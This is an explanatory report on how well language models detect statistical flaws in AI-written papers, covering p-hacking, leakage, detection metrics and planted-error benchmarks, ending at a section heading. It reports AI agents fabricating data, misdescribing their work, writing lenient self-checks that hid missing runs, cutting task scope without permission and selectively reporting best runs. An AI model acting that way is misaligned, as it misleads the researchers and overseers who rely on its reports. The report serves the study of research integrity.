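# Can language models reliably detect statistical flaws in AI-generated research?

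## Statistical flaws in research and how their detection is measured

AI agents can now take a research project from a question to a finished paper, and people increasingly ask other AI models to check the result. Whether those models can reliably detect statistical flaws depends on the type of flaw and on what the reviewing model can see. Any careful reader can spot two numbers in a paper that contradict each other, but if an agent ran fifty experiments and wrote up only the best one, the paper may contain no visible fault.

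The question matters in practice because so many papers are being submitted. In October 2026, Gault (2026) reported that arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), was limiting submissions. Submissions had doubled in two years, and moderators were struggling to keep up. *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026) tied the cap to a wider debate about protecting the scientific literature while AI speeds up low-quality output. Submission counts don't show how many papers are flawed, and the share of AI-written papers with serious flaws has to be measured separately.

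### How an AI agent produces a paper

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) defines a research agent as a system driven by a large language model that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. Some agents only propose ideas, while others carry out every stage. The AI Scientist, presented in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), is a well-documented example of the second kind.

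The AI Scientist starts from a field of machine learning that the user names. It builds an archive of ideas and drops any that too closely resemble published work. It then writes and runs code for the experiments, taking notes after each one. The version that works without a human-written code template does this as a branching search through many variants of the code, starting each new stage from the best-performing variant of the previous one. The system writes the paper by filling in a conference template from its notes and plots. Finally, an automated reviewer produces five reviews of the paper, then weighs them in a further pass to decide whether to accept or reject it.

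The generator model is the model or agent that runs the research and writes the paper. The reviewer model is the model or agent that checks the paper for flaws. A single system can include both, as in The AI Scientist.

In some pipelines, reviewer models act as a filter. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon et al., 2026) describes a system in which critic agents accept work, discard it or send it back with feedback. Once a draft exists, one agent scores it, another runs extra experiments to address the criticism, and a third decides whether the manuscript meets the target venue's standard. If it doesn't, the system revises the idea and repeats the process.

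Elsewhere the reviewer model only advises, and a person or another agent decides what to do with its comments. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. The organisers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) documents that pilot, and *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) calls it the largest deployment to date. A prompt in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) tells the writing agent to send its draft to five independent reviewer agents, assess their findings and have another agent make the corrections.

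### P-values and p-hacking

Several of the flaws that a reviewer model should catch involve the p-value. The American Statistical Association informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value (Wasserstein and Lazar, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). The statistical model usually includes a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. For example, if a coin lands heads 61 times in 100 tosses, p = 0.035, because a fair coin gives a result at least that lopsided about 3.5% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, and it does not measure how biased the coin is.

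The 0.05 threshold limits the error rate of a single test that the researcher chose in advance. It does not limit the error rate of a search. Suppose a researcher tests twenty independent null hypotheses, all of them true. Each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly coming out non-significant, so the chance that at least one comes out significant is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

The researcher is more likely than not to get at least one false positive, and the expected number is 20 × 0.05 = 1. Bland (2004), in *Multiple significance tests and the Bonferroni correction*, works through this calculation and notes that tests on the same group of people are seldom independent. When their results are correlated, the chance of at least one false positive is lower than it would be for independent tests.

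Bland also retells a case that shows how convincing a spurious finding can look. Researchers randomly split the records of 1,073 heart patients into two "treatment" groups that had not been treated differently. Survival did not differ overall, but it differed significantly in the subgroup with the worst prognosis. A reader could easily have explained this by saying that the better treatment helped the sickest patients most.

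The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy for multiple testing, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025. But a reviewer can apply the correction only if the authors disclose how many tests they ran.

P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted result as if it were the only one. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that this undisclosed flexibility greatly raises the rate of false positives, and the same three researchers later named the practice. *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2018) reports simulated experiments in which no effect exists, starting with two groups of 20 observations. Measuring two related outcomes and testing each one and their average raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Testing once, adding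 ten observations per group and testing again gives a rate of 7.7%. Combining both practices with the freedom to drop an experimental condition and to adjust for gender gives a rate of 60.7%.

### Forking paths

P-hacking requires running more than one analysis, but Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one can have the same problem.

Gelman and Loken write a statistical test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of choices that turn data into a test, such as which people to exclude, which variables to control for and which comparison to make. If the researcher fixes φ before seeing the data, the p-value has its usual interpretation. A researcher who tries many values of φ and reports the best result is p-hacking, or "fishing", written T(y; φ_best(y)). With forking paths, written T(y; φ(y)), the researcher computes only one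 test but would have computed a different one if the data had been different.

Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a short mathematics test when its questions concern health care or the military. The theory predicts that context matters. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide how to divide a seven-point scale of party identification and how to treat independents. Each of these choices is defensible, and a researcher can make them without intending to steer the result.

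Even one analysis choice based on the data can raise the false-positive rate. Suppose there is no effect in either sex, but a researcher sees from the averages that the gap is larger among men and therefore tests only the men. If the groups are equally large and equally noisy, this test is significant whenever either of the two possible tests would have been. The false-positive rate is then 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10, about twice the nominal rate, yet the researcher can truthfully report having run one test. *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (Gelman, 2016) therefore argues that disclosing every analysis is not enough, because a valid p-value also depends on what the researchers would have done with other data.

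### Data leakage, post-hoc selection and implausible effects

Much machine-learning research relies on a score rather than a p-value. Researchers train a model on one dataset and measure its performance on another, the test set, which is supposed to represent cases not in the training data.

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data, or from the future, reaches the model or method under test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. Their taxonomy has eight types in three groups. In the first group, training and test data are not cleanly separated, for instance because duplicates of one record land in both. In the second, the model uses an input it should not have,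 as when researchers predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for it. In the third, the test set differs from the population that the claim is about. For example, a model meant to predict gene mutations in new patients needs a test on new patients, not on more images from patients in the training set. All three kinds of leakage usually make the score too high.

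Post-hoc selection is choosing which experiment to report after seeing the test results. Suppose a generator model tries ten variants of a method, each of which would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, and scores every variant on a test of 1,000 questions. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the variants' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 82% on average, so a paper that reports only this variant will overstate the method's accuracy by about two percentage points.

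Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, liken post-hoc selection to both p-hacking and training on the test data. It overlaps with data leakage: *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* classes the repeated use of test data to pick a model as "multi-test leakage". Distinguishing post-hoc selection from other leakage is still useful, because each score can be measured correctly and the bias comes from choosing among them. The standard precaution is to make all such choices on a validation set, separate from the training and test data. An agent that carries its best-performing variant from stage to stage is therefore doing ordinary engineering if the scores come from the validation set, but post-hoc selection if they come from the test set.

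An implausible effect is a reported result that is too large, too regular or arithmetically impossible given the design. If 20 people answer a yes-or-no question, the share who say yes can be 35% or 40%, but not 37%. Other results are arithmetically possible but absurd. To show what p-hacking can do, Nelson and his co-authors moderately p-hacked two real experiments and obtained statistically significant evidence that listening to a song changes a person's age. Unlike the other flaws, an implausible effect is a symptom, and its cause may be p-hacking, leakage, a typing error or fabrication.

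### Where the evidence of a flaw lies

To judge how hard a flaw is to detect, it is more useful to know where the evidence for it is than what the flaw is called.

Some statistical flaws are visible in a paper's text. For example, the abstract and the results table may give different sample sizes, or a reported percentage may be impossible for the number of participants. A reviewer model can check for these flaws using only the paper and some arithmetic.

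Other flaws lie in the design, and authors describe them openly without recognising them as flaws. A methods section might explain that the authors created synthetic copies of rare cases and then split the data into training and test sets. This description contains all the evidence, but a reviewer has to work out that material derived from one case can end up in both sets. Sometimes this takes knowledge of the field, for example to recognise when a blood-pressure drug in a list of inputs is illegitimate.

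Undisclosed selection is usually visible only in the research record, meaning the code, logs and intermediate outputs behind a paper. For AI agents, this record can be unusually complete. The system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) comes with its plans, event logs, claims, reviews, responses and code. Ding and colleagues would also include the random seeds, the policy for selecting results and the points where people intervened. A complete log would contain all ten variants in the example above, including the nine that the paper would leave out.

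Whether a flaw is visible in the paper or only in the research record, such as the code, depends on how much the authors write down. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that most surveys of leakage undercount it because they examine only the papers, and code can contain errors that a reader of the paper would never suspect. The American Statistical Association asks researchers to report the number of hypotheses they explored and every analysis they conducted. If authors complied, readers could find evidence of multiple testing in the paper itself.

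Even a complete record of a study can be insufficient for detecting forking paths, because the analyses that matter are ones that nobody ran. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) observe that ordinary methodological review checks whether an analysis is valid given the path the analyst took, but often cannot determine whether the analyst picked that path because of its result. They propose the m-value, the probability that a defensible analysis of the same data gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. An m-value is calculated by considering different analyses of the same data, unlike a p-value, which considers the same analysis on hypothetical new data. If only four of 200 defensible analyses yield estimates as extreme as the published one, the m-value is about 0.02. That would show that the published result is unusual, but not that anyone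 chose it in bad faith or that the other 196 analyses were better. To estimate an m-value, a reviewer needs the data and the means to reanalyse them many times.

### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and precision

To score a reviewer model, researchers need papers whose flaws they already know. They can collect papers with documented errors, or they can create planted errors by inserting known flaws into papers or proposals. Suppose they assemble 100 papers, 40 with exactly one flaw and 60 that are sound, and the reviewer model performs as follows.

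| | Flawed papers | Sound papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags a flaw | 30 | 12 |
| Reviewer flags nothing | 10 | 48 |

Suppose a reviewer flags 30 of 40 real flaws and wrongly flags 12 of 60 sound papers. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real flaws that the reviewer flags, which here is 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound papers that it wrongly flags, which is 20%. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real flaws, which is 30 of 42, or 71%. Precision also depends on how common flaws are among the papers, so it can change even if the reviewer does not.

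None of these numbers means much alone. A reviewer can get a 100% detection rate by flagging every paper, or a 0% false-alarm rate by flagging none. Overall accuracy can mislead too, since approving all 100 papers would give 60% accuracy without detecting any flaws.

The table also depends on what researchers count as a hit. A reviewer may flag a paper with data leakage because of its small sample and miss the leak. This is a hit if the researchers score only accept-or-reject verdicts, but a miss and a wrong flag if the reviewer must name the actual flaw. When reviewers write long lists of comments, almost any paper will get some criticism, so counting wrong flags may be more informative than counting wrongly flagged papers.

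### What "reliable" would have to mean

When a reviewer is used as a filter, its verdict decides whether a paper passes. Any flaw it misses goes through with apparent approval, and a false alarm means that sound work is rejected or sent back for another revision. The reviewer in the table would approve 58 papers, of which 10 (17%) would be flawed. Whether that is tolerable depends on the use, but a filter needs a high detection rate for each type of flaw that matters. A reviewer could have a fairly high average rate if it caught every arithmetical contradiction but missed every case of undisclosed selection. The detection rate must also hold up when the generator model can revise the paper in response to the verdicts, as in pipelines that loop until the reviewer approves the paper.

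An adviser has to meet a lower and somewhat different standard. A person or another agent checks each flag before acting on it, so the value of the advice depends largely on precision. With the figures above, an editor would check 42 flagged papers to find 30 real flaws, which many editors would consider worth the time. A missed flaw leaves the editor no worse off than before, unless the editor treats the absence of flags as clearance and checks less carefully. In that case the editor is using the adviser as a filter, and the 75% detection rate matters again.

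## What goes wrong in papers written by AI agents

A reviewer's precision depends on how common flaws are. The flaws in AI agents' papers fall into three broad kinds. In invented work, the agent reports data or experiments that never existed. In misreported work, the agent does real work but describes it wrongly, for example by reporting ten runs when there were nine. In faulty inference, the agent draws a conclusion that the work does not support, for example because test data leaked into training or because it treats a correlation as a cause.

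Strictly speaking, faulty inference is a statistical flaw and invented data is not, although implausible numbers may reveal that data was invented. Misreporting can be a statistical flaw, depending on what is misreported. An agent that reports the wrong learning rate has made a factual error, but p-hacking and undisclosed post-hoc selection are both misreporting and faulty inference.

### Into the Unknown

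Early evidence came from small audits. In a 2025 evaluation of The AI Scientist, four of seven completed manuscripts contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers (summarised in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

In October 2026, Lee, Kim and colleagues published a much larger test, *Into the Unknown*. They recruited ten scientists, most connected to US national laboratories, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. The scientists proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers, none of which had been published as far as they knew. One was to work out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also set out the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. An AI model turned the proposals and conditions into task descriptions and grading rubrics, and the scientists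 made 112 edits to them.

Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the task description. The description included the rules of conduct, such as the requirement that every number in the agent's paper trace to a log entry, so the agents knew what the graders would check. They had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers relaunched it to assess its own work and continue if necessary, for up to five rounds. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions.

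A submission had to pass three checks by satisfying every item on each. The integrity check was whether the paper truthfully described work the agent had done. The completeness check was whether the required paper, code and records were all there. The sufficiency check was whether the work met the scientist's standard.

None of the 135 submissions passed all three checks, and 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed it on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) never passed it. Only one submission was complete, and none was sufficient.

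Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into seven overlapping categories. The right-hand column assigns each to the kind of fault it mostly represents.

| Integrity failure | Submissions (of 135) | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 | Misreported work |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 | Misreported work |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | Invented work |
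| Held-out data used in development | 23 | Faulty inference |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Faulty inference |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | Misreported work |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | Invented work |

Many of the mismatches are mundane. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined the released judgments. In typical examples, a paper reports 400 passes through the training data where the logs record 320, or describes an "identical schedule" for conditions that had different ones. Papers failed 52% of the items on whether they matched the code and 38% of those on whether their numbers could be traced. When the researchers labelled individual numbers by hand, they found that about four in five of the unsupported ones were real values from a different experiment, metric or run.

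By contrast, items on selective reporting failed only 5% of the time. This doesn't show that selection was rare, because 128 submissions had inadequate files or records under the completeness check. The required records included a timestamped plan written before the evaluation runs, logs for each random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run) and a list of everything the agent attempted, all of which would help expose undisclosed selection.

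The agents often checked their own work too leniently. Lee and colleagues read the full working records of 64 submissions and found this problem in 58. The agents took narrow checks as proof that they had met broad requirements, or accepted results despite contrary evidence. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from the same faulty schedule. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned experiments were missing, and the agent relied on it in later reviews. In 34 submissions the agents recognised that they had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall instead of trying to fix it, and in 21 they cut the scope of the task without permission.

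### How far to trust the verdicts

These figures come from a model judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was also the best-scoring author. The grading was also strict. The integrity check had about 18 items per submission, and an agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each would pass all 18 only about 40% of the time.

The pass threshold makes a large difference only for the three best agents. If a pass requires only 90% of the items, GPT-6 Astra passes on 13 papers and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 9 each, but the other six agents still pass on none. Those six satisfied only 54% to 67% of the integrity items, so they would fail under any reasonable threshold.

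Favouritism is harder to rule out, because GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers and ranked them first. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions. Claude passed 12, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 6, but it also found the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest. The pass rate clearly depends on the judge, but the two models' agreement on the cleanest papers is some evidence that the ranking does not.

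Lee and colleagues describe two tests of the judge in their appendices. In the first, the scientists criticised anonymised follow-ups to their own papers, and the researchers compared those criticisms with the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. The rubrics covered 94% of the 133 major weaknesses the scientists named, and the judge agreed on 83% of those covered. For 73 criticisms of scientific quality and impact, the rubrics covered 75%, and the judge agreed on 64% of those covered.

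This is good evidence that the judge finds the problems experts find, but it does not validate the integrity verdicts. The comparison counts only criticisms, so it resembles a detection rate and does not measure false alarms. The scientists answered three questions, none of which was whether the numbers matched the logs. The papers came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison cannot show whether GPT-6 Astra judges its own papers too leniently.

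The other test measured consistency. GPT-6 Astra graded 52 submissions four times each and reached the same integrity verdict all four times on 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. The published results use a majority of four gradings, which removes some of this inconsistency. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can be consistently wrong.

The exact figure of 114 deserves little weight. The finding that six of the nine agents routinely misdescribed their work is much more reliable, as is the gap between agents. That gap suggests that the base rate is changing quickly, since Claude Opus 5 satisfied 60% of the integrity items and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, satisfied 90%.

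### When an honest result is impossible

The problems in *Into the Unknown* were hard, but an agent could always report honestly on what it had done. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tests what agents do when they cannot complete a task honestly. Its 33 scenarios use 11 kinds of trap, such as an empty data file or an instruction to use a service for which the agent has no access key. Each scenario is designed so that the right response is to admit that the task cannot be done. Seven models from late 2025 and early 2026 attempted every scenario, for 231 runs in total, and human annotators labelled the results using checklists written in advance.

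The annotators found explicit misconduct in 36 runs (15.6%) and labelled a further 43 as flawed, meaning poor or incomplete but not dishonest. The 34.2% that other papers tend to quote combines both groups, so it is not a rate of dishonesty. It also doesn't estimate how many AI-written papers have problems, because Yang and colleagues designed every scenario to provoke a problem.

How often agents produced misconduct or flawed work varied by trap, from 95% of runs where they could not comply with a stated constraint to 81% where data were missing, 62% where a procedure had gaps and 52% where the data could easily lead to a causal mistake. In one missing-data scenario, the sensor data file had column headings but no rows. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature readings for machines that did not exist, and drew up a maintenance schedule.

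In one scenario, a causal trap led to faulty inference. A retailer set each month's advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so high sales caused high spending, and high spending may also have caused high sales. Gemini 3.1 Pro noted the problem in a code comment, but it ran a regression that did not solve it and reported a return on advertising of about 1,100%. A reviewer who saw the report but not the code would have to find the problem unaided.

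The system prompt forbade agents to stop or report failure, which may explain some of this behavior. To test this, Yang and colleagues ran the missing-data scenarios three times with those instructions and three times without them. Agents made up data in 57% of runs with the instructions and 56% without them, but undisclosed fabrication fell from 21% of runs to 3% when the instructions were removed. (According to the paper's text, every model invented data in every such scenario, but the paper's own counts contradict this.) An instruction that looks harmless to the person who writes it can therefore make the same fault much harder for a reviewer to find.

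Two traps concern statistical flaws that machine-learning researchers know well, tuning on the test set and reporting only the favourable metrics. Neither trap produced a bad run, but this is weak evidence for Yang and colleagues' inference that models have learned such explicit norms well. Each trap accounts for only 21 runs, and if the runs were independent, a true failure rate of 13% would still give no failures about one time in twenty. The temptation was also slight. In the test-set scenarios, agents received ordinary training, validation and test files and a published score for comparison, and could simply have reported a lower score. The projects in Into the Unknown were much longer, and the judge found that 23 of 135 submissions had used held-out data in development.

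The labels also have limits, because Yang and colleagues did the annotation themselves and did not measure agreement between annotators. They tried using a language model to annotate the runs, giving it the checklist and either the final report or the full record of the run, but its accuracy stayed below 85%. Labeling every run free of misconduct would have been 84% accurate.

### Scientific slop

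A different complaint about AI-written papers is that each part looks plausible but the parts do not add up to an argument. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, call this "scientific slop" and define six measures of it:

- tables, figures and sections that no other section refers to
- sentences that mostly repeat earlier sections
- claims in the introduction with nothing leading up to them
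- citations that the text does not compare or connect with other work
- diagrams of a method cluttered with results or experimental details
- tables of results without a single concrete example

Researchers paired 390 AI-written papers with human-written papers on the same problem. Of the AI papers, 247 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 venue for AI-written research. The other 143 came from FARS, an automated system that produced 166 papers in its first public deployment. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026, *FARS*) collected volunteer reviews of 140 FARS papers and list integrity issues among the recurring failures.

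The combined slop score correctly identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The best conventional detector of AI text reached 68.7%, and two automated reviewers that read the full papers reached 68.5% and 61.5%. The measure of missing cross-references alone did better than the combined score, at 90.5%. The combined score did much worse when papers were scored one at a time. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human papers, it caught only 27% of the AI ones.

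It is also unclear whether the score detects AI authorship or lower quality. Leading venues had accepted every human paper in the comparison, so the papers in each pair differ in quality as well as authorship. Oh and colleagues themselves show that papers with more slop received lower ratings among submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR.

More importantly, none of the six measures tests the statistics. A paper could cross-reference every table, build up each claim carefully and still base its results on leaked test data, while a sound experiment can have a badly organised write-up. Slop is mostly a problem with the writing, so a reviewer that penalises it may appear to be checking the science when it is not.

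### How common are statistical flaws?

An audit in which people made the final judgments gives a better idea of the base rate. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 code repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve on published AI models. They excluded 92, mostly because datasets or model files were unavailable. For the remaining 96, three Claude models flagged possible problems, and three researchers checked each problem and inspected the repositories where the models had found none.

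The report and the code were inconsistent in 28 of the 96 repositories (29%). The most common problem, in 10 repositories, was a method that differed substantially from its description. Seven repositories (7%) had data leakage. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported figures in 33 cases, but eight of those still had an inconsistency, so reproducing a paper's figures does not guarantee that the paper describes the method correctly.

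The 7% for leakage and the 17% for misuse of held-out data in *Into the Unknown* are probably the nearest available estimates for a specific statistical flaw. They come from different systems and use different definitions, and the 17% depends on a model judge. There is no comparable figure for p-hacking or undisclosed selection, but such selection does happen. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this in passing or not at all.

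Agents do not always chase positive findings, though. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report two case studies in which they read all of the agents' committed code and the models' raw output. Seven of the 11 people they had asked expected the agents to p-hack or cherry-pick. Instead, the agents dropped their initial marketable claims in favour of negative results. Two case studies are too few to establish a rate.

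A reviewer's flags would be less reliable at these base rates than in the earlier worked example. If that reviewer looked only for leakage, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, its precision would fall from 71% to about 44% if 17% of papers had leakage, and to about 23% if 7% did. At 7%, an editor who followed up every flag would check more than three papers without leakage for each one that had it.

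## How often models find errors planted in a paper

The worked examples so far used an assumed detection rate of 75%. Researchers measure actual rates by planting errors in papers and counting how many a reviewer model finds. In tests published in 2026, the best systems found roughly 70% to 80% of the planted errors. However, most of these errors were contradictions that a careful reader could spot in the text, and few were statistical flaws.

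### How a planted-error test works

Researchers plant errors by editing real papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, had an AI model read each paper's source file and propose an edit of a given type. One preprint described a 200-fold speed-up that cut a computation from about 13 hours to 4 minutes. The model changed 4 minutes to 6 minutes, which no longer fits the other two figures.

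The researchers then check the edit. Zubeldia and colleagues' software accepted an edit only if the original passage occurred exactly once and the altered document still compiled. These checks do not test whether the new text is wrong, so some researchers also inspect a sample by hand. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 of their planted errors and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. A reviewer model that rightly ignores a harmless edit is still marked as having missed an error, which makes its measured detection rate slightly too low.

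The reviewer model then reads the altered paper. Researchers may ask it for an ordinary referee report or tell it which kinds of error to look for, and this choice can change the result a great deal.

Other models usually judge whether the reviewer's flags match the planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues used three judge models from different companies and took the majority verdict. Detection rates from different studies are not directly comparable because the studies use different standards. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, counted an error as detected if the reviewer picked out the faulty passage, whereas Nguyen and colleagues also required the reviewer's explanation to identify the planted error.

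Finally, the reviewer model reads a clean copy of the paper, and the researchers count how many of the model's flags are wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues included this step, but Nguyen and colleagues did not. Xi and colleagues instead limited each model to ten guesses so that it could not flag everything.

A related test, *Tampered ML* (2026), presents a sound and a flawed version of the same experiment design and asks which is better.

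### Early benchmarks

Reviewer models did badly on two benchmarks from 2025. One of them, SPOT, introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025), uses real errors instead of planted ones. It contains 91 errors from 83 papers. The papers' own authors had acknowledged all of these errors, which led to corrections or retractions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of its flags matched a listed error, and Son and colleagues counted every other flag as wrong. SPOT also includes few statistical errors. Only four concern statistical reporting and two concern the experimental setup, while 37 are faulty equations or proofs and 27 are duplicated figures.

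Newer models do much better on part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 equation and proof errors from mathematics and computer science. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. Google's tool, which splits a paper into segments and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%.

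Jayaram and colleagues list these scores beside the original 21.1%, but the comparison makes progress look greater than it is. The 21.1% covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated figures, where o3 found no errors even in four attempts. On equations and proofs alone, o3 found 62.6% within four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, as they acknowledge.

FLAWS, the benchmark by Xi and colleagues, contains 713 machine-learning papers, each with one planted error that undermines a central claim. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors with ten guesses and 19.2% with three. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the errors, and the detection rates are low partly because Xi and colleagues discarded any errors that looked too easy or that the model that wrote them could find in the altered paper. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's remained. A detection rate therefore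 depends heavily on how hard the errors are, as well as on how good the reviewer is.

### Twelve reviewers and 357 errors

Zubeldia and colleagues controlled for difficulty by grading it. They took 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 machine-learning preprints, all posted after the training data of the tested models ended. They planted errors of four types:

- citations that misstate what the cited paper found
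- numbers that contradict other numbers in the paper
- mistakes in equations
- "general issues", which range from typos to an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper

Each of the four types of error had subtle, clear and blatant versions. A subtle numerical error might be a difference in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one might be two shares of a whole that add up to 115%. Every paper had three altered copies, each with one error of each type. That made 180 errors in the machine learning papers and 177 in the astrophysics papers, one of which had too few equations to alter.

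Twelve reviewer systems read the papers. Six made a single call to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with each model tested on two prompts. One prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other was almost 6,000 words of structured instructions on what to check and how. Two more systems used the same prompts with Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers. The table gives the share of planted errors that these eight systems found.

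| Reviewer | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, structured | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.9% | 81.1% | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 72.2% | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 51.1% | 11.9% | 37.3% |
| Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) | 34.4% | 73.3% | 28.8% | 61.0% |

GPT-5.5 with structured instructions found the most errors overall in the machine learning papers, 81.1%. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, found the most in the astrophysics papers, 70.6%. It combines models from three companies, runs code to check numbers and equations, and retrieves cited papers. In the machine learning papers, Skepthical found 76.7% of the errors, which is not significantly different from GPT-5.5's score.

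The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found about 50 percentage points more of the errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro in both fields. AI reviewers can therefore find anywhere from most of the planted errors to almost none. Two small open models trained specifically to review papers found less than 3%. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, had more success with a small model trained to investigate a paper step by step. It found 27% of the logical errors planted in 115 papers, compared with 21% for the best of the other reviewers they tested.

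Structured instructions helped the weaker models most. They raised Gemini's detection rate by 40 percentage points on machine learning papers and 25 on astrophysics papers, and Claude's by 28 and 17. GPT-5.5 gained 17 points on machine learning but less than one on astrophysics. Much of the benefit came from telling the model what to look for. A 471-word version of the instructions produced most of the gain for GPT-5.5 and Claude.

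Whether Claude Code used its tools also depended on the instructions. It only read the paper and replied when given one sentence, but with the structured instructions it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts across the astrophysics runs. It found 91.1% of the numerical errors in those runs, the highest rate of any system.

All three underlying models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the leading authors in *Into the Unknown*, so current models may score higher.

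### Which errors the models missed

In astrophysics, reviewer models had the most trouble with citation errors. GPT-5.5 with structured instructions found 79.5% of the numerical errors but only 18.2% of the citation errors. A wrong number could be checked against the rest of the paper, but the evidence for a misquoted result was often in a different paper. Skepthical, which had to retrieve the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors. Claude Code, which could have retrieved them but never did, found 26.7%.

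In machine learning, by contrast, retrieval made little difference. GPT-5.5 found 57.8% of citation errors without it, and Skepthical found 53.3% with it. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute this to the models' knowledge of the machine-learning literature and to the errors themselves, since someone familiar with the field could reject more of them from memory. A reviewer model can sometimes use background knowledge to make up for missing evidence, but it can't work out from that knowledge how many experiments an agent ran.

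Blatant errors were generally easier to find than subtle ones. The strongest systems still found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors.

General issues did not follow this pattern. In machine learning, the nine more capable reviewers detected an average of 71% of subtle general issues, 45% of clear ones and 81% of blatant ones. The subtle errors were things like typos and repeated words, so a reviewer could get a respectable average by proofreading well. The clear errors included methods that did not match the results and references to evidence that appeared nowhere in the paper, which are much closer to the faults found in AI agents' papers.

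### Wrong flags

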